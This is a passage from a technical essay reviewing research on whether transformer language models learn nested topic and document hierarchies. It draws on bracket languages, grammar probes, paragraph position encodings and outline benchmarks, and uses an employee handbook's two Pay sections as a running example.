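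The average includes each word's inner product with itself, so embeddings in which each word resembles only itself also satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that "sick" and "parental" have similar vectors, though trained models often show such similarity.

### Tests on artificial text and Wikipedia

Li and colleagues then relaxed the assumptions. They generated documents of 100 to 150 words from ten topics of ten words each, using LDA's unequal topic mixtures, and trained the keys, queries and values together. When the trained value matrix had nearly uniform blocks, the attention weight between different words from the same topic was 1.4 to 1.7 times the weight between words from different topics.

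For real text, they fitted 100 LDA topics to a sample of Wikipedia and tested five pretrained models. One was BERT, an encoder that learned largely by filling in masked words. They dropped common words such as "the", kept only the most probable words for each topic (15 in BERT's case) and assigned each word to one topic. They also corrected for sentence length, since longer sentences have smaller weights and usually more topics. The table gives the average for different words on the same topic divided by the average for words on different topics:

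| Model | Embedding similarity | Attention weight | Attention weight if words may have several topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 | 1.70 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| BERT before training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparison with the untrained model shows that the preference comes from training, but it is modest in most models and shrinks when words can have several topics, as they do in real language. With longer word lists and several topics per word, BERT's embeddings were no more similar within topics than between them.

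Part of the effect may also come from words that often occur together. In BERT, the word pairs that co-occurred most had a slightly higher average attention weight than pairs from the same topic (0.0075 against 0.0066), but their embeddings were less similar (0.32 against 0.47). Li and colleagues conjecture that co-occurrence does not explain everything, and the embeddings support this better than the attention weights do.

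### Why the two Pay passages end up together

The handbook's two Pay passages differ only in their numbers, so LDA would give both almost the same mixture of topics. Adding separate topics for sick leave and parental leave would not help, because neither passage contains words from those topics.

The attention pattern in the theorem has the same problem, because its weights depend only on whether two words are identical, share a topic or belong to different topics. The word "pay" in the sick-leave passage attends equally to "pay" in the parental-leave passage and to the other "pay" in its own sentence. It also attends equally to the headings "Sick" and "Parental", since both are leave words. A flat grouping does not record which heading each passage falls under.

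The theorem does not support the premise that attention cannot nest topics, because its training documents contain no nesting to learn. Each document's topics are chosen at random, so sick leave appears with parental leave no more often than with travel expenses, and nothing in the data suggests that two topics share a parent. Word order carries no information either, so headings could not mark where a section begins. The proof also covers only a single layer, and stacked layers trained on tree-structured data can do more.

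### Later work on related and nested topics

The later paper *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) relaxes some of these assumptions by letting a word carry several concepts at once, so that "dog" can be both an animal and a mammal. It proves that one attention layer followed by a small network can learn to label words from examples in the prompt. But its model represents different concepts as vectors at right angles, which leaves out the fact that every mammal is an animal.

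Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, trained a single attention layer on two topics together. They define a topic by which words take priority as the next word, given the last word of the input. They proved that the resulting model keeps the priorities of the input's topic, apart from possible ties, and that longer inputs make a change of topic less likely. Their topics are not arranged in a hierarchy.

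Nested topic models exist in statistics. *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models* (2024) examines whether a tree of topics, with soccer and hockey under sports for example, can be learned from data. But no one appears to have proved a result like Li and colleagues' for attention trained on documents with nested topics.

The closest result concerns word meanings. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words closer together in a taxonomy occur near each other more often. For a taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted the average strength of co-occurrence between words $d$ steps apart in the tree as $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$.

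Take "flower" and "tree", which are both plants, and "bird" and "fish", which are both animals. Words under the same parent are two steps apart, and a plant is four steps from an animal. In the matrix of co-occurrence strengths for these four words, the contrast between plants and animals has the eigenvalue

$$f(0) + f(2) - 2f(4) = 2.11$$

while the contrast between flower and tree has the eigenvalue $f(0) - f(2) = 1.80$. A larger eigenvalue means that more of the variation among the word vectors lies along that contrast. Because $f$ falls with distance, the broad division always outranks the narrow one. The word vectors therefore reflect the tree from its largest branches to its smallest, though the calculation uses only pairs of words.

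Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this for word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word from nearby words. They found the same pattern in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to score possible next tokens. So pairwise statistics can produce nesting, at least among word meanings, which counts against the third premise in its strongest form. But the result does not extend to the handbook, because their theory gives each word the same vector in every context and so cannot distinguish the two Pay passages. They leave the training of full transformers as an open problem.

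## How stacked layers represent nested structure

Li and colleagues' single layer could not have learned a tree of topics, because its training documents did not contain one. To test nesting, researchers have used artificial languages in which every sentence has an exact tree structure. They study both capacity, meaning whether any setting of a transformer's matrices tracks a tree correctly, and learning, meaning whether training finds such a setting.

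### Nested brackets

The simplest of these languages consist only of brackets. Dyck-$k$ contains every string that nests $k$ types of bracket correctly, so "([])" belongs to Dyck-2 and "([)]" does not. If each section opens with a bracket of its own type and closes with the matching one, the handbook's chapter on leave is also a Dyck string:

(Leave (Parental (Pay Pay) Parental) (Sick (Pay Pay) Sick) Leave)

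The depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The current section is the most recently opened one that is still open. After the last "Pay)", the current section is "(Sick", because "(Parental" has already closed. A program would track this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to a pile and removing it when its closing bracket appears.

Nested brackets can also represent grammatical structure. A context-free grammar generates text by replacing a symbol such as "sentence" with other symbols, such as "noun phrase" and "verb phrase", until only words remain. These replacements form a tree. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that simple operations on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, yield every context-free language.

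### Limits on a network of fixed size

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can model Dyck-2 well at every length. The proof for ordinary softmax attention assumes that the scores stay within fixed bounds, so no token in an input of $n$ tokens can receive more than a constant times $1/n$ of the weight. Replacing one earlier token therefore changes the final vector by an amount that also shrinks like $1/n$.

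Suppose the next token in a long string must close a bracket that opened far back. Switching that bracket from round to square changes the correct token but barely changes the vector, so the network makes nearly the same prediction in both cases. As $n$ grows, its accuracy in choosing between round and square falls to chance. This adds at least 0.69 nats to the average loss at such positions, where a perfect predictor would have no loss on that choice.

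Hahn proved a stronger result for hard attention, in which each head takes all its information from the token with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the tokens can draw the attention of every head. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the other tokens, however long the input is, so such a network cannot check whether brackets are balanced, even when there is only one type.

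As Hahn points out, these limits are asymptotic. For any maximum length, some transformer handles every string up to that length, but the number of layers or heads, or the size of the matrix entries, must grow as the maximum grows.

### Two layers for nesting of limited depth

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) replied in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* by limiting the nesting depth to $D$, since clauses inside clauses rarely go more than three deep in natural language. They built a network with $D+1$ layers of hard attention that removes one level of nesting per layer. In the handbook string, where $D=3$, the first layer matches the two "Pay" pairs, the second matches "Parental" and "Sick", the third matches "Leave", and the fourth checks that nothing remains unmatched.

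They also built a network that predicts the next token with only two layers, whatever the depth limit. Its first layer puts equal weight on every token so far, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. At the second "Pay)", which is token 8, the average is 2/8, the depth divided by the position. The layer then removes the division using layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. It also turns the depth $d$ into a point on a circle at the angle $\arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}$, so that two points have a dot product of 1 only if their depths are equal.

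In the second layer, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\,(c_i \cdot c_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2\,o_j$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the points for the two depths, and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The three terms favour equal depth, a recent position and an opening bracket. With $D=3$ and $n=8$, the scores for the last "Pay)" are:

| Position | Token | Depth | Score |
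|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Leave | 1 | 171.6 |
| 2 | (Parental | 2 | 182.25 |
| 3 | (Pay | 3 | 168.5 |
| 4 | Pay) | 2 | 180.5 |
| 5 | Parental) | 1 | 170.1 |
| 6 | (Sick | 2 | 182.75 |
| 7 | (Pay | 3 | 169.0 |
| 8 | Pay) | 2 | 181.0 |

The highest score belongs to "(Sick", the section that is still open. In the earlier toy calculation, a single layer without position information gave "Parental" and "Sick" equal weight. Here the first layer supplies the depth, and the second uses it to find the right branch.

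However, "(Sick" beats "(Parental" by only the distance between them divided by $n$, so the gap shrinks as the input grows. A softmax over these scores would put 0.53 of the weight on "(Sick" and 0.32 on "(Parental", so the construction uses a head that takes only the top score. It also needs numerical precision that grows with $\log n$. For example, telling 100,000 positions apart takes 17 binary digits. The construction uses little memory, about $\log k$ numbers per token in each layer. A recurrent network needs about $D \log k$.

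Hahn's argument does not rule out Yao and colleagues' construction for ordinary attention, because layer normalization can magnify the tiny differences that long inputs leave behind. To see whether training finds such solutions, they trained two-layer transformers on 16 bracket languages, with 2 to 128 types and depths of 3 to 15. The networks predicted the right closing bracket more than 99.9% of the time at the training lengths and more than 94% of the time on longer strings. Accuracy on longer strings depended on how the network encoded position. In the language they studied most closely, a single number proportional to position worked on strings twice as long as those in training, while sine and cosine vectors and learned vectors did not. On ordinary text, the single number gave a slightly higher loss than learned vectors.

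Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found attention patterns in trained networks that were compatible with a stack. Their networks needed a start symbol, which tokens can attend to when no bracket is open. Even with it, accuracy on long Dyck-2 strings was 58.82%, and without it the network failed completely.

### Grammars in general

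Later work removed the limit on nesting depth. Hayakawa and Sato (2024) proved that a fixed number of layers can recognise Dyck-$k$ for any $k$ if precision grows with $\log n$, as cited in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026).

Brackets are an easy case because each one shows its own type and direction. For context-free languages in general, Jerad and colleagues proved that a transformer can recognize any such language if it repeats some of its layers about $\log N$ times for an input of $N$ tokens and has on the order of $N^6$ blank padding tokens as working space. At 100 tokens, $N^6$ is a trillion. If every string has at most one parse tree, $N^3$ padding tokens are enough, with about $\log^2 N$ repetitions.

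In their experiments, the best of five training runs reached only 83% accuracy on Dyck-2, although a fixed-depth transformer can recognise it in principle. Repeating layers and adding padding raised this to 87%. The largest gain, from 67% to 75%, came on logical formulas written with each operator after its operands, a task that probably does require more layers for longer inputs.

### A tree with eight leaves

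Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, studied what a transformer learns from training on a task whose exact answer is known. They generated sequences from a tree in which every symbol produces two symbols below it, and the transformer receives the bottom row. A table $M$ gives the probability $M_{abc}$ that symbol $a$ produces the pair $b$, $c$. No pair can come from two different parent symbols, so the whole tree can be reconstructed from a complete sequence.

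A smaller tree than theirs shows how this works. Suppose it has three layers of branching and eight leaves, with only two symbols, X and Y. X produces XX with probability 0.9 and YY with probability 0.1, while Y produces XY with probability 0.6 and YX with probability 0.4. The root is equally likely to be X or Y. The task is to predict the hidden fourth leaf in

X X | Y ? | X X | X Y

Belief propagation solves this exactly by passing probabilities up the tree and then back down. On the way up, XX can come only from X and XY only from Y, so the first, third and fourth pairs have the parents X, X and Y. The last two parents form the pair XY, so the symbol above the right half is Y.

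On the way down, each step to a right-hand child $c$ has the form

$$D(c) = \sum_{a,b} D(a)\, M_{abc}\, U(b)$$

where $D$ is the weight coming down and $U$ the weight that came up from the left-hand sibling. Steps to left-hand children swap the roles of $b$ and $c$.

1. The root must produce Y on the right, which Y does through XY and X does through YY. The left half's symbol is therefore X with weight 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or Y with weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
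2. That symbol must produce X as the parent of the first pair. The second pair's parent is then X with weight 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, or Y with weight 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.
3. The second pair starts with Y. A parent X would make the hidden leaf Y, with weight 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.027, and a parent Y would make it X, with weight 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012.

Dividing by the total gives a 69% chance of Y. Using less of the tree gives a different answer:

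| Leaves used | Chance that the hidden leaf is Y |
|---|---|
| Third leaf only | 46% |
| First three leaves | 53% |
| All seven | 69% |

Hierarchical filtering lets the experimenter choose how much of this structure the data contain. With the filter at level $k$, the symbols $k$ steps below the root depend on the root but are otherwise independent of one another. Everything below them follows the usual rules. In the eight-leaf tree, $k=0$ leaves the whole tree intact, $k=1$ keeps correlations within each half, $k=2$ keeps them within each pair, and $k=3$ makes all the leaves independent given the root. Each filtered version has its own form of belief propagation, so comparing a network's predictions with each form shows how many levels of the tree the network is using.

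### Layers that climb the tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer encoders to fill in one hidden leaf in trees with 16 leaves and four symbols. The networks' predictions closely matched the full probabilities from belief propagation, although training supplied only the correct symbol.

When tested on filtered sequences, a network trained on unfiltered data reached the same accuracy as ordinary belief propagation. Belief propagation is suboptimal on these sequences because it assumes correlations that the filter has removed. Matching its accuracy here is stronger evidence of a shared computation than high scores on familiar data, which many methods could achieve.

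The network learned the tree from the bottom up. Its predictions first resembled those of belief propagation on the most heavily filtered tree, then came to match those on versions with more and more levels.

The attention maps show a similar order across the layers. When the leaves were independent given the root, the maps were almost uniform. With less filtering, they showed blocks of up to about $2^{4-k}$ tokens. With the full tree, early layers mainly combined neighbouring leaves, and later layers combined larger blocks. In the eight-leaf example, the hidden leaf would gather information from the third leaf in layer 1, the first pair in layer 2 and the right half in layer 3.

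To check this, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict a property from another network's internal vectors. Probes on a given layer accurately identified a leaf's ancestors up to about the matching level of the tree, but did worse on ancestors above it.

Ordinary belief propagation makes an upward pass and then a downward pass, which takes six steps for a tree with three layers, so it is surprising that three attention layers could be enough. Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed a transformer that does both passes at once, using extra memory for each token. They present it as proof that the network can do such a computation, not as an exact description of what training produced.

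Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, explain why the lower levels come first. In their Random Hierarchy Model, a similar set of fixed trees with random rules, the typical squared correlation between two leaves is

$$\langle C^2 \rangle \simeq \frac{1-f}{v^3\, m^{d}}$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols, $m$ is the number of rules per symbol, $f$ is the share of possible child strings that the rules use, and $d$ is the number of steps between the leaves through the tree. The fourth leaf is two steps from the third, four from the first and six from the eighth. With $m=4$, the typical correlation falls by a factor of four for each extra level, so a network needs more examples to detect the higher levels.

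They also compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. The convolutional networks improved faster as the training data grew. This supports explicit hierarchy in principle, because a network whose connections follow the tree can learn it from less data. However, every tree in these experiments had the same regular shape, so the filters always lined up with it. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' networks also benefited from fixed shapes, since the fourth leaf's sibling is always the third and a head can find it by position alone. Documents lack this regularity because their sections vary in length.

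### Trees whose shapes vary

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 12-layer left-to-right transformer, on strings from artificial grammars in which each symbol expands into two or three others. The strings could be up to 729 tokens long, and a short stretch could often fit several parts of the grammar. The strings the trained model generated almost always obeyed the grammar. Probes could recover each string's parse tree from the model's internal vectors, although the training data never included the trees.

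For the hardest grammar, probes on a version with RoPE identified the ancestor just below the root 94.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for DeBERTa, an encoder trained to fill in masked tokens, and 68.6% for an untrained network. Most of DeBERTa's score therefore did not depend on training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked token can usually be recovered from about 20 tokens around it, so the task puts little pressure on the model to learn the upper levels.

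The left-to-right models stored information about a subtree at its last token. After correcting for distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that these end tokens attended most to the nearest earlier end tokens. This resembles parsing by dynamic programming, which combines solutions for adjacent short pieces of a string into solutions for longer ones. In the handbook, the last token of the sick-leave section would use information from the last token of the parental-leave section to build a representation of the chapter on leave.

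Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, explain how a network could learn such trees. The network has to work out which tokens belong together, and which parent they came from when more than one would fit. Their algorithm measures how strongly adjacent pairs and triples of tokens correlate with the symbol at the root. It groups pairs and triples with the same pattern of correlations under one parent, replaces them with that parent, and repeats this one level up. From this algorithm, they predict that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size. Experiments with convolutional networks and transformers agreed with the prediction. However, the training examples were labeled with the root symbol, and ordinary text has no such labels.

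### Long training and nested examples

In these experiments, a model could predict well only by using the tree. Other studies use data that a simpler rule also fits. One task is to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Here, moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary both give the right answer. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary incorrectly gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

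*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers strongly preferred the rule based on word order. Murty, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Their networks soon did well on familiar kinds of sentence, but accuracy on new structures kept rising long afterwards, during runs of 300,000 steps. Average accuracy reached about 80% on tasks where earlier work had reported less than 20%. Murty and colleagues call this delayed improvement structural grokking. It happened most often in networks of intermediate depth and rarely in those with very few or very many layers.

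Long training is not enough without suitable data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, also trained models for 300,000 steps, with 50 random seeds for each dataset and a side task of copying statements. The models strongly favoured the tree rule when every copied statement had a clause between its subject and main verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but all 50 runs failed to learn it when no statement had one.

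With mixed data, some runs settled on the tree rule, others on the word-order rule, and some kept switching between them. Qin and colleagues note that *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) had already shown that the two rules can coexist and compete within a model during training.

### From grammar trees to topic trees

The capacity result carries over best to documents. Outlines are usually shallow, so a transformer with a few layers could keep track of which sections are open, provided it can recognise where they begin and end. But a section usually ends only when another starts, so the network must infer the level of each heading to know which sections have ended. It must also track sections over much longer distances. Strings from a grammar fitted to English sentences average 28 tokens, according to Allen-Zhu and Li, while a handbook might have 50,000. If a layer averaged over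 every token in the handbook, as in Yao and colleagues' construction, one heading would change the average by only 1/50,000. Giving weight only to headings could avoid this, but the network would have to learn to do so.

The nearly perfect recovery of trees from artificial grammars does not carry over to ordinary prose. In an artificial grammar, one wrong symbol can make a string invalid, so a model must track the tree to predict well. Section numbers are almost as strict, and Allen-Zhu and Li give the example that 3.1 can be followed only by 3.1.1, 3.2 or 4. Ordinary prose is much looser. The word "salary" can appear in a section on leave, and a model that has lost track of the section may predict most of the next words almost as well. Two editors might also divide the same text differently, so there may be no single correct tree for a probe to recover.

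The order of learning may not carry over to documents either. Correlations between individual tokens fall quickly with distance in the artificial trees, but a topic affects hundreds of words at once, and many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. The broadest divisions were the most prominent in Nava and Wyart's word vectors, whereas the transformers in these experiments learned the smallest blocks first. None of these experiments shows which order applies to the sections of a document.

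The results on shortcuts suggest that a transformer may have little need to learn the outline of ordinary documents. Once a subsection begins, the text usually continues to the next heading without returning to the parent section, so a model can often identify the right section by using the last leave heading before a passage. A closer counterpart to the interrupted sentences would be a section called "How to apply" that follows "Sick leave" and covers both kinds of leave. This section belongs directly under "Leave", but a model relying on the nearest heading that names a kind of leave would place it under "Sick leave". Only documents with sections like this would penalise the shortcut during training.

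## Whether trained models track paragraphs and sections

A transformer might learn the outlines of ordinary documents even if it has little need for them. Researchers have looked for outlines in models' internal vectors, tested whether models use headings when processing text, and asked models to write outlines.

### Probes on scientific papers

Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues (2024), in *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers*, tested LED and LongT5, two models built for long inputs. They converted 2,499 papers from F1000Research, a scientific publishing platform, into trees of headings and paragraphs, but gave the models only the plain text. They then trained a probe, a single linear layer, to predict facts about each tree from the models' internal vectors. For facts about a pair of elements, they concatenated the two elements' vectors.

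Two controls helped to show where a correct answer came from. In one, the model read each heading or paragraph alone, without the rest of the paper. In the other, Buchmann and colleagues kept the word embeddings but reset all the other weights to random values. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent:

| Question | LED | LED, element alone | LED, random weights | LongT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
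| Is this a section heading, a subsection heading or a paragraph? | 94 | 93 | 88 | 95 |
| Is one element the parent of the other? | 86 | 85 | 83 | 86 |
| Is one element an ancestor of the other? | 90 | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| Do the two elements share a parent? | 65 | 60 | 58 | 66 |
| Where does this element come among those with the same parent? | 86 | 66 | 56 | 92 |
| How deep in the tree is this element? | 84 | 82 | 74 | 88 |
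| How many steps separate the two elements in the tree? | 41 | 41 | 35 | 43 |

Both trained models beat their controls on every question, so they learned something about document structure from training. Reading the whole paper helped most with an element's place among its siblings, where LED gained 21 points and LongT5 gained 31 over reading the element alone. It added less than three points on parents and ancestors in either model. A paragraph about p-values probably belongs under "Statistical analysis" whatever surrounds it, so a model can get most of the answer from the wording alone. The handbook's Pay passages have no such clue, so a high score on these papers is weak evidence that a model would put those passages in the right branch.

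The low score on shared parents surprised Buchmann and colleagues, because knowing the parents of two elements is enough to tell whether they are siblings. The probe may be partly responsible, since a linear layer adds a score for one element to a score for the other, and such a sum cannot in general check whether the two elements match. The probe can learn that headings are more likely than paragraphs to be parents, which may be why even the network with random weights reached 83% on the parent question.

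### Adding marks for structure

Buchmann and colleagues then gave the models the structure directly. They put a special token before each element, or added a vector to its tokens, to mark its type or its depth in the tree. For comparison, they also tried putting the same separator token before every element, which marks the boundaries but not the hierarchy. After further training, the models had to pick out the passages that support an answer, in language-processing papers and in reports of clinical trials. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed passages and wrong ones:

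| Task | Model | No marks | Separators only | Best marks for type or depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing papers | LED | 42.1 | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| Language-processing papers | LongT5 | 52.1 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
| Clinical trial reports | LED | 61.6 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Clinical trial reports | LongT5 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 77.2 |

On the clinical reports, separators alone produced most of the gain. Adding type and depth improved results by about two points on the language-processing papers and 0.3 to 1.3 on the clinical reports. The last column overstates this benefit because it takes the best of eight designs in each row. Marking the boundaries between elements may therefore help a model more than showing it the document's hierarchy.

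Versions of LongT5 that did better on the parent probe also tended to select evidence better, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.65 on the two tasks. Buchmann and colleagues take this as a sign that a better internal record of structure improves results, but the added marks could have raised both scores independently. When writing answers or classifying trial outcomes, versions with higher probe scores mostly did slightly worse.

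### Headings and blank lines in newer models

LED (2020) and LongT5 (2022) are not left-to-right models of the kind in general use now. Newer studies cover such models, but their scope is narrower.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, tested whether five left-to-right models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters use chapter headings to predict the prose that follows. The texts were 21 works of narrative or sustained argument, each in one version with Markdown headings, such as "## CHAPTER IV.", and another with the same headings as plain lines. For the 12 works whose headings were bare labels, Freeburg made a third version without the heading lines.

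Switching from Markdown to plain lines made no measurable difference. Deleting the lines made the prose harder to predict in all five models, by 0.22 to 0.58 thousandths of a nat per byte. Over 1,000 bytes, or somewhat less than 200 words, this adds up to 0.2 to 0.6 nats, which makes the passage about 1.25 to 1.8 times less likely. Since the deleted labels contained no topic words, the models were probably using the boundary itself. But a chapter break is a single level of division, so the result does not show that models track sections within sections.

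Freeburg also describes how headings disappear from training data. C4, a widely used collection of web text, includes only lines that end in sentence punctuation, which excludes nearly all headings. Meta's engineers stripped Markdown from the web text for Llama 3. In four recent model families, over 95% of pretraining tokens also came in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. At that length, a 50,000-token handbook would be split into at least seven pieces, many of them without their chapter's heading.

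Models also respond to the boundaries between whole documents. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a question and a series of retrieved documents. The question's tokens attended most to the documents at the beginning and end of the series. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so it depended on the visible divisions as well as position. The documents again formed a flat list, with none nested inside another.

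Other studies examine the text a model is writing. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) trained a linear map to decode the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's internal vectors at the blank line before it. The decoded text was at least in a related subject area in 76% of cases, compared with 51% for a model given only the first ten tokens of the real paragraph and 4% for a model given nothing. In Gemma-2-9B, the next topic became prominent only at the blank line. They also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the vectors at its start. The result matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of attempts, but few attempts recovered any details. A 3B model therefore seems to carry a plan for the next paragraph, but little that a linear map can recover about later sections.

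Explicit trees are easier to find. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models trace paths through small trees given in the prompt, and recovered each node's depth and the distance between nodes from the models' vectors. Erasing the part of the vectors that held this information sharply reduced accuracy. A depth probe trained on trees one or two levels deep worked poorly on deeper trees, but the distance probe transferred well. Both signals were weaker in the models' written reasoning on maths problems.

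### A separate coordinate for paragraphs

Xiang built paragraph structure into a small model and tested what the model did with it. Because reading order does not determine where paragraphs begin, Xiang numbered each token by its paragraph, its sentence within the paragraph, and its place within the sentence. For example, the fifth token of the fourth sentence of the third paragraph has the position (3, 4, 5).

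Each number gets its own share of the query and key vectors, which rotate as in RoPE. With one pair of vector entries per coordinate, the dot product before scaling is

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{g=1}^{3} q_g^{\top}\, R\big((p'_g - p_g)\,\theta_g\big)\, k_g$$

where $p_g$ is the query's coordinate at level $g$, $p'_g$ is the key's, and $\theta_g$ is the turn per step. The score can then depend on how many paragraphs apart two tokens are, separately from their places within sentences. Earlier designs had used two levels. *Sentence-Permuted Paragraph Generation* (2021) added separate position vectors for the sentence and for the token within it, and *HiRoPE* (2024) divided RoPE between functions and tokens in source code.

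Because the coordinates are separate, Xiang could change a token's paragraph number and nothing else. In the text "This is what I love. You are the reason.", attention from "You" to the first sentence fell to roughly a twentieth of its previous level when Xiang assigned the second sentence to a new paragraph.

To test this more widely, Xiang trained models on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), web pages (OpenWebText) and Python code, where blocks between blank lines counted as paragraphs. Xiang then either merged two real paragraphs by giving them the same number or split one paragraph in two. Xiang measured attention after subtracting its usual decline with distance, on a scale where 0 is the typical level within a paragraph and 1 is the average effect of a real boundary. Splits produced effects of 1.06 to 1.52, at least as large as those of real boundaries. Merging more than removed the boundary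 effect on pairs of tokens, taking it from 1 to −0.3 in both prose collections and to −2.8 in code.

A model might respond to any number in the paragraph slot, whether or not it matched the text. Xiang therefore fed the trained models real paragraph numbers, a regular grid that started a new "paragraph" every 64 to 132 tokens, random labels, or the same number throughout. The table gives the loss in nats per token. The last row is a separate model that trained with standard RoPE:

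| Paragraph coordinate | Code | WikiText-2 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.383 | 5.411 | 5.622 |
| Regular grid | 2.480 | 5.479 | 5.683 |
| Random | 2.641 | 5.562 | 5.720 |
| Constant | 2.720 | 5.758 | 5.922 |
| None (standard RoPE) | 2.385 | 5.383 | 5.593 |

Replacing the real paragraph number with a constant raised the loss by 0.30 to 0.35 nats, so the models depended heavily on this coordinate. But much of the increase probably has little to do with paragraphs. A constant number gives the same coordinates to tokens at the same place in different paragraphs, so the model also loses information about order. The regular grid, which keeps the order and gets only the boundaries wrong, raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.10 nats.

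The comparison with standard RoPE matters more to the argument for explicit hierarchy. The paragraph coordinate did not improve results on code, and it raised the loss by about 0.5% on both prose collections. Even if a model trained with a coordinate relies on it, a model trained without it may do just as well.

Xiang also trained models on random paragraph labels that changed at every step. These models also attended less across their labelled boundaries, so reduced attention alone is not a sign of real structure. Real labels had a stronger effect than random ones in code and WikiText-2. At the deepest point of the fitted curves for code, attention to other paragraphs was about 54% lower than attention to equally distant tokens in the same paragraph with real labels, and 21% lower with random labels. The figures for WikiText-2 were 38% and 20%. In OpenWebText they were 26% and 28%, and Xiang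 could not distinguish the two conditions.

An appendix reports how well a probe could tell whether a token was in the same paragraph as the one before it, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. At the last layer of the models with standard RoPE, the probe reached 61% on WikiText-2 and 68% on the other two collections, compared with 85% to 95% for models with the real paragraph coordinate. The standard models therefore held a weak signal of paragraph boundaries. They were small, with eight layers and a context of 1,024 tokens, and were trained for 5,000 steps. Xiang ran only three of each kind.

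The merge and split results apply to a paragraph channel that Xiang added to the network, so they do not show how an ordinary model handles a blank line. The channel also would not be enough to answer the employee's question about sick pay, because it numbers paragraphs in order without indicating that the seventh belongs to "Sick leave".

### Writing an outline on request

Producing an outline is a different task from using one while reading. A model could copy every numbered heading into a correct table of contents without linking any passage to its section. It could also answer the sick-pay question correctly but misplace a heading from elsewhere in the handbook when outlining it.

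*From Context to EDUs* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models produce a document's structure, using StructBench, a set of 248 web pages and PDFs in English and Chinese, from 300 to 50,000 words long. Human annotators marked the structure of each document, and the test scored only the upper levels of the tree. Claude Sonnet 4, the best general model in the test, got the whole tree right for 43% of the documents, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for o3. This measure is strict, because one wrong heading fails the document. On average, o3's trees needed fewer changes to correct than GPT-4.1's (5.5 against 6.4). The general models often invented subsections or flattened deep hierarchies.

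Zhou and colleagues' own model, LingoEDU, has only four billion parameters and got 50% of the trees right after training on thousands of annotated documents. A version with 1.7 billion parameters got 48%. LingoEDU beat Claude Sonnet 4 despite its small size, which suggests that part of the task is learning the annotators' conventions, such as how finely to divide a text, and a prompt may not convey these. The general models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

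Length adds another difficulty. *Heading Hierarchy Reconstruction for Complex and Long Documents with Level-Wise Multimodal Memory* (2026) introduces a benchmark with documents of up to 387 pages, some with more than a thousand headings. It reports that as the list of headings grows, models that work from page images are more likely to omit headings, repeat them or assign them inconsistent levels. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) prompts a model for a table of contents and instructs it not to invent, merge or omit headings, or to skip levels.

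Such errors matter when a system uses the model's headings for search. A flattened outline of the handbook would list both Pay sections directly under "Leave", without the level that separates illness from parenthood.

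## How models use text far from the question

A model that could read the whole handbook and reliably find the right passage would have little need for an outline. The fourth premise in the case for explicit hierarchy is that models cannot do this, because they make poor use of text far from the question. Three different causes could produce such failures:

- Position: the evidence sits in an unfavourable place, such as the middle of the input.
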